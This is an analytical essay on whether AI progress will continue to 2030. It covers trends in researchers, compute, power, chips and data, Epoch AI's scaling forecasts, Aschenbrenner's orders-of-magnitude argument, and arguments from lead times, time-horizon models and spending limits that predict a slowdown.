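Many of the people now at these firms trained at universities. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that about 21% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2004, and almost 70% did in 2020. Industry's hiring of AI faculty had also risen eightfold since 2006. More recently, researchers have often moved between firms or into new companies. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, left to start Ineffable Intelligence in 2026.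 In August 2026 Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left to launch Discovery Loop with three colleagues.

Industry already hires 70% of new PhDs, so hiring every graduate would raise its yearly intake to only 1.4 times the current number. The number of graduates is also growing slowly. The Council of Economic Advisers found that the number of doctorates in all fields relevant to AI software had grown 2.9% a year since 2015. In 2022, American universities awarded only 205 doctorates in artificial intelligence itself and 1,484 in computer science.

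Firms that can't find enough people with doctorates can hire people without them, and OpenAI has hired some researchers straight out of high school. The number of bachelor's and master's degrees in AI-related fields grew more than 8% a year. Firms can also recruit from other disciplines, including mathematics, neuroscience and psychology. Recruiting from abroad is becoming harder for American employers. Foreign citizens earned 59% of AI-related doctorates at American universities in 2022, but the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell 80% in the latest year, according to Stanford HAI.

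Researchers who stay at universities have far less compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that companies owned 40% of the computing power of AI supercomputers in 2019 and 80% in 2025, with governments and universities owning most of the rest. A university group running eight H100 chips without interruption at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would need about three years to do the computation used to train GPT-3 and about 5,000 years for Grok 4.

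Academics can avoid part of this cost by studying models that others have trained. Uploads of models to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, more than tripled between 2023 and 2025. But developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, so outsiders usually cannot check how a model was made or repeat the work. Researchers can still do useful work with smaller models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, built Olmo 3.1 Think with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4, and matched the larger model on several benchmarks by selecting the training data carefully.

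### People and compute on the same scale

The number of people working on AI has grown more slowly than compute on almost every measure. The table shows each measure's growth as a yearly multiple and a doubling time.

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| US doctorates relevant to AI software | 1.03× | 24 years | 2015 to 2022 |
| AI publications | 1.09× | 8 years | 2013 to 2024 |
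| Research and engineering hiring, whole sector | 1.23× | 3.3 years | since 2022 |
| Research and engineering staff, Google DeepMind | 1.27× | 2.9 years | since 2022 |
| NeurIPS submissions | 1.29× | 2.7 years | 2017 to 2025 |
| Research and engineering staff, OpenAI | 2× | 1 year | since 2022 |
| Research and engineering staff, Anthropic | 2.5× | 9 months | since 2022 |
| AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | since 2024 |
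| World stock of AI chips | about 3× | 8 months | 2025 |
| OpenAI's compute | about 4× | 6 months | end of 2023 to end of 2025 |
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | 5 months | since 2020 |

Anthropic is the exception, since its technical staff has grown as fast as world chip sales, though from a very small base. Its spending on compute has still grown faster than its staff, at 4× a year, compared with 3× at OpenAI. Compute spending per member of technical staff has grown about 1.6× a year at Anthropic and 1.5× at OpenAI. Measured in hardware rather than spending, OpenAI's compute has doubled about twice for each doubling of its technical staff.

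The gap is wider for the industry as a whole. If technical staff grew 23% in 2025, the rate for the whole sector, while the stock of chips tripled, then chips per person grew about 2.4×. Compute per researcher is therefore rising rapidly at the firms even though universities are short of compute. These figures don't show whether an extra researcher adds as much to progress as a matching increase in compute.

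Unlike H100-equivalents, which give more weight to better chips, headcounts treat every researcher alike. They also leave out work done by AI systems. In September 2026 Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code, according to Mint. The company's average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, although more code does not necessarily mean more research. At OpenAI, researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

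## The view that growing inputs will carry progress to 2030

In *Artificial intelligence has advanced despite having few resources dedicated to its development* (Our World in Data, 2023), Max Roser uses the same counts of money, papers and people to make the simplest argument for continued progress. Companies invested about 30 times as much in AI in 2021 as in 2013, after adjusting for inflation. The numbers of publications, conferences and doctorates also grew, and researchers began to use AI to develop AI systems. The field advanced quickly when money and researchers were scarce, so Roser expects it to keep advancing now that it has more of both.

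This argument is hard to refute because it assumes only that extra resources have some effect, but that assumption is too weak to imply a rate of progress or a date. Thirty times the money could buy much less than thirty times the progress. If it bought thirty times the training compute, the 2020 scaling law would predict a loss only about 16% lower. Roser also adjusts for inflation with American consumer prices, so the adjusted figures measure what the money could have bought in consumer goods rather than how much computing or research it paid for.

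### Whether training could keep growing

In August 2024 Epoch AI published a more exact version of the argument, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* It estimated that training compute was growing about 4× a year, faster than mobile phone adoption (2×) or human genome sequencing (3.3×) had grown at their peaks. Six more years at that rate would take the largest training run from about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the amount used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, to about 2 × 10^29. Such a run would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's, the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

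The researchers examined whether electrical power, chips, data or latency (the delays that remain however many chips a developer uses) would make a run of that size impossible. For each constraint, they estimated the largest run, lasting two to nine months, that one developer could complete by 2030. The ranges below are their 80% intervals.

### Power and chips

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100 chips. Each H100 needs about 1,700 watts at peak, including cooling and supporting equipment, so the run needed about 27 megawatts. Epoch AI expected that by 2030 chips would do four times as much calculation per watt, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would double that, and runs would last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed for a run of a given size by a factor of 24, so a run 5,000 times larger than Llama's would need about 200 times the power,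 or roughly 6 gigawatts.

A single site might supply 1 to 5 gigawatts, enough for a training run of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Amazon had signed a contract for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which is close to the lower power figure, and OpenAI and Microsoft were reportedly planning a campus close to the upper one. A developer could get more power by spreading the run over several sites.

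1. American data centres had a capacity of about 40 gigawatts. Growth of 15% a year would raise this to about 90 by 2030.
2. Uses other than AI would need about 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI.
3. The largest developer might hold 33% of the AI capacity and devote 80% of its share to one run, which gives about 8 gigawatts.

After allowing for uncertainty at each step, the researchers arrived at 2 to 45 gigawatts, or 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP.

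Distance between the sites would not prevent this. The data centres must exchange updates after every batch of training data. On an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, each exchange would take at least 0.11 seconds, but a 300-day run could still reach 6 × 10^31 FLOP. The capacity of the links is a tighter limit than distance. With a single network switch of the kind available in 2024, a run could reach only about 3 × 10^28 FLOP, but developers can install many switches side by side at a small fraction of the cost of the chips.

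The second step now looks too cautious. By the end of 2025, the AI chips sold worldwide needed about 29.6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, according to Stanford HAI. About 72% of compute has gone to the United States, so if power is distributed the same way, the American share was already about 21 gigawatts. In 2024 Epoch AI deliberately counted only the growth that utilities and analysts were forecasting, and left out power stations that developers might pay for themselves. It calculated that power would add only about 40% to the cost of the chips in 2030, even if developers had to fund every new plant. New transmission lines were a greater obstacle because they typically take about ten years to complete.

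The researchers estimated how many chips the world would need from the number one training run would use. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs 16 to 20 million H100-equivalents working for six months at about 40% of their peak 8-bit speed. If one developer can obtain a fifth of the global supply, that supply must be close to 100 million H100-equivalents.

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures almost all leading AI chips, had plenty of silicon. Two million H100s would use only about 5% of its capacity for that type of chip. The shortages were in high-bandwidth memory and in packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. TSMC planned to expand its packaging capacity by 60% a year through 2026, and forecasts for growth in memory ranged from 45% to 60% a year. The researchers therefore assumed that chip production would grow by 30% to 100% a year and that each chip would become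 faster.

In the median case, one developer could use 100 million H100-equivalents for a single training run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP. The range was 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents, or 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP, so even the low end was half the target.

### Data

A larger run also needs more data. Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 scaling law implies that a developer gets the most from its compute by training on about 20 tokens per parameter. At six operations per parameter per token, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would then use about 800 trillion tokens. The largest known training sets in 2024 had about 15 trillion. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion after removing duplicates, enough for a run of about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. Developers discard poor text, which shrinks the supply, but they can train on the rest several times. Epoch AI assumed these two effects roughly cancel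 out.

Text alone would therefore fall short, but images and video might make up the difference. The internet has about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. If each image or second of video is worth 22 tokens, they would add about 400 trillion tokens, bringing the total to 900 trillion, just above what the run needs. However, 22 is a guess within a range of 2 to 290, and nobody knows how much a model learns about reasoning from pictures. The resulting range, 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, is by far the widest of the four.

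The calculation left out synthetic data, which AI systems generate themselves. Generating enough of it might take about as much compute as the training run, which would double the total. Stanford HAI reviewed the research in 2026 and found no definitive evidence that synthetic data can replace human data in pre-training. Mixing the two can speed up training by a factor of five to ten, but the finished model is no better than one trained on real data. Training on synthetic data alone has worked for small models and narrow tasks, but not for large general-purpose models.

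New human text may also be scarcer than the 2024 analysis assumed. The analysis projected that the stock of web text would grow by half by 2030. But Graphite estimates, in a figure cited by Stanford HAI, that AI systems have produced more than half of newly published online content since January 2025. Firms have begun to pay for text they can't get freely, as Amazon did in a licensing agreement with the New York Times in May 2025.

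Synthetic data has worked better in post-training, the later phase in which developers refine a model. Researchers have used it to improve how models reason and handle long documents. Post-training also needs little human data. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025) cites R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1's reasoning training started from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems with checkable answers, and the model generated trillions of tokens while working on them.

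Developers who run short of text can keep using compute by moving more of it into post-training. This works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. A shortage of text might therefore leave total training compute on trend but make progress more uneven across subjects.

### Latency and the combined estimate

Latency limits a run because some of its steps have to happen in order. The model learns from one batch of data before it starts the next, and each batch has to pass through the network's layers one after another. The length of a run, T, therefore has a minimum:

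T ≥ t × L × D / B

Here t is the least time a batch needs to pass through one layer and back, L the number of layers, D the number of tokens in the training data, and B the number in each batch. More chips do not reduce t. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size the model learns little more from a larger batch.

A nine-month run could reach at most 6 × 10^31 FLOP if t is about 110 microseconds and each batch has 60 million tokens, which may be the batch size OpenAI used for GPT-4. Chips in different servers take longer to communicate, which raises t to about 400 microseconds and lowers the limit to 7 × 10^30 FLOP. Epoch AI's final range assumes that larger models can use somewhat larger batches.

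| Constraint | What one developer could use by 2030 | Largest run, FLOP | Low end compared with 2 × 10^29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | 0.05× |
| Power, several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 0.1× |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 0.5× |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 0.3× |
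| Latency | batches of 60 million tokens or more | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 15× |

A training run has to stay within all four limits, so the tightest one determines how large it can be. Power is most likely to be the tightest, followed by chips. For a run spread across several sites, the range for the power limit has a logarithmic midpoint of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. The researchers also allowed for the limits to move together, since a boom that pays for more chips would probably pay for more power too.

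Even if available power were at the bottom of its estimated range, the largest training run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Training compute would have grown by slightly less than 3× a year since 2024, so even the low end of the forecast implies continued, though slower, growth.

### Adding money and benchmarks

The chips for a three-month training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would cost about $200 billion. The 2024 analysis did not try to settle whether anyone would pay that much. *AI in 2030* examines that question and what the buyers would get. Google DeepMind commissioned the report, and Google has an interest in the answer, though the conclusions are Epoch AI's own.

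The forecast assumes that recent growth rates will continue unless there is a clear obstacle. On that basis, the largest models of 2030 would take about 10^29 FLOP to train, roughly 1,000 times as much as the largest models of 2025. AI developers' revenue had been growing about 3× a year. If that growth continued, revenue would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, enough to support the hardware purchases that such training would require.

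To see whether customers could plausibly spend so much, the researchers modelled the value of automating office work. People could do about 34% of American work tasks remotely. If AI doubled output in a tenth of those tasks, gross domestic product would rise by 1% to 2%. Doubling output in half of them would raise it by 6% to 10%. The model does not include a timeline.

These forecasts support one another in a loop. More compute makes models more capable, customers pay more for them, and that revenue, along with the hope of more, funds further compute. This is a stronger argument than four separate trend lines because it explains why the trends should continue. It also means that a failure in one would spread to the others.

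The 2024 power estimate assumed that training runs would become three times longer. By 2025 Epoch AI thought their length might level off, and some reports suggested that frontier runs had already settled at around two months. Shorter runs need more power for the same compute, which makes the forecast harder to meet. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP that lasted no longer than Llama's would need about 17 gigawatts instead of 6. The same calculation gives about 9 gigawatts for 10^29 FLOP, close to the 10 that the researchers get by extending past growth in power.

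The supply of chips, by contrast, is more than sufficient. *AI in 2030* projects a world stock of 600 million H100-equivalents by 2030. A two-month training run of 10^29 FLOP would use about 24 million of them, or 4% of the total, if they ran at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed. To reach 600 million, the stock would have to roughly double every year from the end of 2025, which is slower than it has grown recently.

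To forecast capabilities, the researchers collected the best scores on each benchmark at the time of each model's release and fitted an S-shaped curve to them. If the trends of 2025 continued, models would solve SWE-bench, a set of small software repairs, in 2026. They would solve RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that take people about eight hours, in 2027, and could solve the difficult mathematics problems of FrontierMath as early as that year. They would not solve open-ended biology questions until about 2030, though that forecast is more uncertain.

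The curves plot scores against dates and do not use training compute. They therefore include the effects of better methods, better data and longer reasoning, and would continue to hold only if all of these kept improving together. Separate evidence links scores to compute. On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, training compute accounts for about 45% of the variation in scores among models. Compute clearly matters, but predictions of a model's score from its compute alone would often be far off.

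Epoch AI thinks several things could plausibly break the trend. Investors could lose confidence, governments could regulate AI tightly, or chips or power could run short. AI systems could also take over much of AI research, which would make progress faster than the forecast. Epoch AI thinks a sudden gain in efficiency is less likely to disrupt compute growth, because the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, did not do so when it appeared in 2017.

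### Aschenbrenner's sum

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reached a bolder conclusion from similar trends in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He counts progress in orders of magnitude and adds up the gains from three sources: more training compute, better algorithms, and "unhobbling". "Unhobbling" is his term for changes that let people get more use out of a model's existing abilities, such as training it to follow instructions, letting it reason in steps and giving it tools.

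| Source of progress | GPT-2 to GPT-4, 2019 to 2023 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 | Measured or judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude | 2 to 3 | past estimated from public information, future judged from spending plans |
| Algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 | past partly measured, future judged |
| Sum of the two | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 | |
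| Unhobbling | from raw text predictor to chatbot | from chatbot to agent | judged, with no figure in the sum |

Five orders of magnitude is a factor of 100,000. In Aschenbrenner's illustration, if GPT-4 took three months to train, a leading developer in 2027 could train an equally good model in about a minute.

His best guess of five orders of magnitude is close to recent trends, since four years of growth at 5× a year for compute and 3× for algorithms come to 4.7. But if algorithms contribute two, his central figure, three must come from compute, which is the top of its range. He thought two from compute very likely but three only plausible, since three would require a cluster costing more than $100 billion.

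Unhobbling has no unit of measurement, unlike the first two terms, which share one. Yet Aschenbrenner's forecast depends heavily on it, because the systems he expects by 2027 could do the work of an AI researcher. He argues by analogy that GPT-2 wrote like a preschool child and GPT-4 like a clever high-school student, so an equal increase in effective compute should bring another step of the same size. No measurement shows that equal increases produce equal steps of this kind, or that the next step after a high-school student is a professional. Aschenbrenner himself named the shortage of data as a major source of uncertainty.

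The sum is still useful to someone who rejects his conclusion, because compute, algorithms and unhobbling are separate parts of it. A reader can accept the figures for the first two and use a more cautious judgement about unhobbling.

### Feasible, likely and useful

Critics can accept the calculations about power and chips and still object that developers may choose not to scale as far as they could. Epoch AI replies that developers don't have to commit the full $200 billion in advance. They can pay for each generation of hardware after seeing what the last one earned, and in 2025 the spending plans of AI companies and chipmakers already matched the trend until 2028.

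That reply is persuasive as long as revenue keeps tripling. The researchers' own historical comparison shows how it could fail. Investment in information technology reached hundreds of billions of dollars in 1999, but online sales took about a decade to reach a similar level, and the dotcom crash came in between. Investors in 1999 were broadly right about the internet, but a similar interruption would still make a forecast for 2030 wrong.

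A second objection is that growth in inputs doesn't guarantee more useful models. In late 2024 journalists reported that researchers at leading laboratories were disappointed with their newest models, and many commentators concluded that scaling had "hit a wall". Epoch AI points out that this phrase covers several different claims.

The strongest claim is that the scaling laws have broken down, so that more compute no longer improves a model's predictions of text. The researchers found little public evidence for that. A weaker claim is that the predictions still improve but the models do not get correspondingly better at tasks. To test this, they compared OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with the earlier GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 scored about 20% higher on GPQA and 26% higher on a set of hard mathematics problems. Across many models, ten times the compute had recently brought gains of 14% and 19% on the same tests,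 so GPT-4.5 did roughly as well as expected for its size. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and outsiders have to estimate how much compute each one used.

The researchers agree with a third claim, that each increase has become harder to achieve. They reject a fourth, that developers will stop enlarging training runs because letting models reason for longer gains them more. A better-trained model gets more from the same amount of reasoning, so a developer has good reason to spend similar amounts on training and reasoning.

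This evidence doesn't show that higher benchmark scores make a model more useful at work. Epoch AI concedes that benchmark tasks are artificial. Almost all the problems in SWE-bench Verified involve changes to only one or two files, and each comes with a test that determines whether the repair worked. No benchmark fully covered a job such as building a new database from a general description. Epoch AI replies that earlier benchmarks had the same faults, and that models that solved them still became better at related work.

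Evidence from workplaces gives this some support. Most field studies found that AI made programmers 20% to 70% more productive, though one rigorous study found that it slowed them down by 20%. Revenue is also evidence that the models are useful, but it can rise without the models improving if more people adopt them.

*AI in 2030* does not predict when AI will match people at all mental work. By its own account, it cannot forecast progress on tasks where models have so far made none, or tell how much more scaling those tasks would need. The only prediction it treats as almost certain is that by 2030 scientists will have AI assistants at least as helpful as the ones programmers had in 2025. It says these assistants will likely raise productivity in research outside the laboratory by at least 10% to 20%.

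## The view that compute growth will slow and progress with it

People who expect a slowdown argue that compute will start to grow more slowly at some point before about 2030, and that capability will then rise more slowly too. Each expansion of developers' computing capacity costs more and takes longer to build than the last, and some kinds of training now gain little from each extra chip. Developers may be able to carry out a training run of 10^29 FLOP eventually, but not by 2030.

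### Bigger projects take longer

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argue in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (September 2025) that longer lead times will slow the growth of compute. A lead time is the time between deciding on a computing project and using what it produces.

Edelman and Ho argue that a thousandfold increase in compute would probably cost at least a thousand times as much, and that nobody knows what it would earn. The second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre alone needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Edelman and Ho therefore expect investors to fund growth in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to check the returns from each stage before paying for the next. If each stage takes longer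 to build, investors also wait longer to learn whether it paid off.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
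| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Cloud firms let customers reserve hundreds or a few thousand chips at a few days' notice, enough for a run of about 10^24 FLOP. Meta needed six months to add 10,000 chips to a research supercomputer. Beyond that scale, developers need new buildings, and construction times vary widely. The data-centre firm Crusoe aimed to expand its campus in Abilene, Texas, to 1.2 gigawatts within two years of starting construction, while Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, had a lead time of four to five years. The largest orders would require more chip factories. Factory equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and TSMC expected construction in Arizona to take about three years, not counting permits.

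Investment rises 10,000-fold from the top of the table to the bottom, and the lead time rises from almost nothing to between four and five years. This gives Edelman and Ho's rule of thumb of about one extra year for each tenfold increase in investment. The rule depends heavily on the last row, where the argument about cautious investors is also weakest. Chip factories serve the whole industry, so TSMC can start building one before any single AI developer has seen the returns on its last data centre.

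### How one year per tenfold delays a cluster by five

Edelman and Ho estimated that OpenAI had a little over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025. They based its growth rate, 2.2× a year, on OpenAI's annual compute spending, which rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to about $13 billion in mid-2025. At that pace OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Allowing for longer lead times, they moved the date to around 2035.

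Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes only 1.8 tenfold increases, so adding one year for each would move the date to about 2032. The other three years come from the stages in between. Each stage has to wait for the one before it, and Edelman and Ho let the delays accumulate.

A simple calculation reproduces their result. Suppose each 2.2× increase in compute used to take OpenAI one year, and now takes an extra year for every tenfold increase in its compute since 2025. The first 2.2× increase then takes about 1.2 years, the third 1.9 and the fifth 2.5. OpenAI would reach $1 trillion after 10.2 years instead of 5.3, a delay of 4.9 years. By then, its compute would be growing only about 1.3× a year.

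The length of the delay is quite sensitive to the rule of thumb. The article's best guess is one year per factor of ten, but its discussion of uncertainty treats eight months as the main estimate and four as plausible. In the same calculation, eight months would give a total delay of just over three years, and four months about a year and a half.

OpenAI's compute spending has also grown faster than Edelman and Ho assumed, and Epoch AI now estimates the growth at 3× a year. At that rate, with a full year added for each tenfold increase, the trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2032. Edelman and Ho's starting figure may also have been too low. At about $38 billion per gigawatt, the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would have cost about $70 billion to build.

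Spending has so far sped up, although the argument predicted a slowdown. This is weak evidence about the early 2030s, because developers have not yet placed orders that depend on new chip factories, but it does count against the argument's premise about investors. Anthropic planned infrastructure worth several times its annual revenue, and in August 2026 Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's case that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth at the leading laboratories.

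Faster construction could also shorten the delays. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, while a project of that size typically takes one to two years. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money, and a government that treated AI as a national emergency could pay for several stages at once. Edelman and Ho accept all this and still expect lead times to lengthen. Colossus partly supports them because xAI saved time on a building, while a developer that needs new chip factories would have to build those faster.

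### From slower compute to slower progress

Edelman and Ho expect less compute to mean slower progress, but they don't calculate how much slower. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, do so with a model of two equations. The first is

Y = F(AC)

where Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute and A is the gain from better algorithms. AC is therefore effective compute, and F is whatever function turns it into a time horizon. The second equation comes from the economics of research and describes how algorithms improve:

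dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A increases, and E is experiment compute. The positive constant λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β, also positive, sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

This equation has no term for researchers. Whitfill and his co-authors assume that experiments are what limits progress, because machine learning is an empirical subject and people have to run experiments to find out what works. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* presents the same reasoning as a sceptic's argument. The assumption rules out a feedback loop in which AI systems keep accelerating AI research without more hardware.

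The main result follows in five steps.

1. Divide the second equation by A. The growth rate of algorithms is then proportional to E^λ / A^β, so more experiments raise it and past improvements lower it.
2. That rate can hold steady only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast. If experiments pull ahead, algorithms improve faster until they catch up. In the long run, algorithms therefore grow at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute.
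3. Suppose a developer divides its research compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions. Both then grow at the same rate, g, and effective compute grows at (1 + λ/β)g.
4. Time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In this model, that requires F to be a power law: every doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor, 2^γ.
5. The horizon therefore grows at γ(1 + λ/β)g. If g halves, so does the growth of the horizon.

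These growth rates are logarithmic, so half of 4× a year is 2× a year. With the paper's values of about 0.45 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, the horizon doubles about every seven months when research compute grows 4× a year, and about every 14 months when it grows 2× a year. By the paper's estimate, if human researchers are added to the equation, halving compute growth still cuts the horizon's growth by about 45%, rather than 50%.

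### The evidence for the model

Whitfill and colleagues tested the first equation on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes trained with nearly the same methods, so A stays fixed while C varies. If F is a power law, a graph of the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of training compute should be a straight line, with the same slope for both families.

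They had 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute. For most of these, they estimated the time horizon from benchmark scores. For Llama, they measured it on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. A single slope explained most of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark, with an R² of 0.906.

The line flattened among the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same amount of text, which is less than ideal for the biggest. The researchers therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss, using the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. This raised the R² to 0.949.

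This is reasonable support for a power law, but it comes from only two families of models. It also doesn't test the second equation, because a comparison that holds methods fixed can't show what makes them improve. The paper does not call the evidence decisive. It also uses its slope to estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5× a year, close to Ho and colleagues' figure, but the 95% interval runs from about 1.9× to 37×.

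The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, reported by The Information in September 2025, and assumes that growth then continues at the 2029–2030 rate. Compute roughly follows its past trend until about 2028 and grows more slowly afterwards. This slowdown would delay from 2029 to 2033 the point at which AI systems succeed half the time at tasks that take a person a month. For success 80% of the time, the delay is seven years.

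Delays are longer for higher targets because more of the remaining doublings fall in the slow period. A curved relation between compute and horizon, with returns that diminish as models grow, lengthens the delays further. The curve fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better than the straight line (R² of 0.972), and with the curve the delay for one-week tasks rises from two years to seven.

### The forecast against the figures for 2026

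The fourth step of the derivation requires constant growth, and METR's revised measurements from January 2026 cast doubt on that assumption. The long-run trend was a doubling about every seven months (213 days). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, down from 109 before the revision. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* (2026) gives a revised figure of 131 days since 2023.

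Faster growth in compute can explain only a little of this. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's research compute had grown at almost the same rate as the time horizon, about 3.3× a year. OpenAI's total compute grew about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025. If its research compute grew as fast, the doubling time under their model would shorten from 213 days to about 183.

Part of the acceleration comes from the revision itself. METR lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Another part may be a temporary gain from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and developers adjust it to favour whatever led to correct answers. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes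 up a sizeable share of compute.

Forecasts based on the old trend looked too low early in the year. The trend implied a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher wrote that their software engineering forecasts from a month earlier already seemed much too conservative.

At the faster pace of one doubling every 131 days, AI systems would reach a time horizon of one working month in 2027 rather than 2033, before compute growth slows in the scenario. A working month is about 167 hours, five doublings from the horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. Whitfill and colleagues could still be right that progress slows in proportion to compute growth, but the slowdown would then delay tasks much longer than a month.

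OpenAI's more recent plans fit the early part of their scenario. The company has committed $50 billion to compute for 2026, triple what it spent in 2025, and internally forecasts a capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of the year, Epoch AI calculates that capacity will have grown 2.5× a year since 2025. The plans are little evidence about the years after 2028, except that faster growth now means reaching any limit on total spending sooner.

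### When spending can no longer grow

Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, bases his argument on the price of the system that trains the largest model.

| Year | Training system | Cost | FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips (GPT-4) | not given | 7 × 10^18 |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | $4 billion to $5 billion | 10^20 |
| 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in Abilene | $22 billion to $28 billion | 1.1 × 10^21 |
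| 2028 | projected | $140 billion | 1.5 × 10^22 |
| 2030 | projected | $770 billion | not given |

The speed of AI training systems grew about 3.55× a year from 2022 to 2026. Performance per dollar improved roughly 1.4× a year, and higher spending accounted for the rest. Nesov considers spending $140 billion on a training system in 2028 barely plausible, and he doubts that anyone will pay $770 billion in 2030 unless AI is far more capable by then. Once spending stops rising, speed would grow only about 1.4× a year. Training systems would become about 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028, but another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

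His second concern is text, which he expects developers to run out of sooner than Epoch AI's calculation suggests. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some of the parameters are used for each token. This saves compute but requires more data. When one parameter in 32 is active, the best ratio of tokens to active parameters is about six times as high as for an ordinary model. Nesov multiplies the 40 tokens per parameter that Meta found best for Llama 3 by six to get 240. At that ratio, a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP would need about 1,400 trillion tokens, whereas Epoch AI estimated 800 trillion for a run four times larger.

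Developers can train a model on the same data more than once. Using the same text five times is almost as good as having five times as much text, and up to 15 repetitions still help somewhat. A 2028 model might therefore train on the same 100 trillion tokens 14 times, though Nesov doubts this would work well.

Reinforcement learning could make up for the shortage if it teaches models new abilities, but Nesov cites research in which it mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Models with this training solved more problems than the original models when given a few attempts at each, but fewer when given many. The original models pulled ahead at somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the benchmark, and longer training did not raise that number. Nesov wrote this in spring 2025, when developers had used little compute for such training, and expected the question to be mostly settled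 by 2028.

Readers of the post disputed how much growth would slow more than whether it would slow. One reader estimated that compute would later grow about 1.55× a year, based on growth in chip production (1.3×) and chip efficiency (1.2×). Nesov agreed that this was plausible, since investment might still rise about 1.1× a year, and moved his date for the second factor of 2,000 from 2050 to 2045. Another reader pointed out that chipmakers would spend less on research if their sales stopped growing, so even 1.4× a year might not last.

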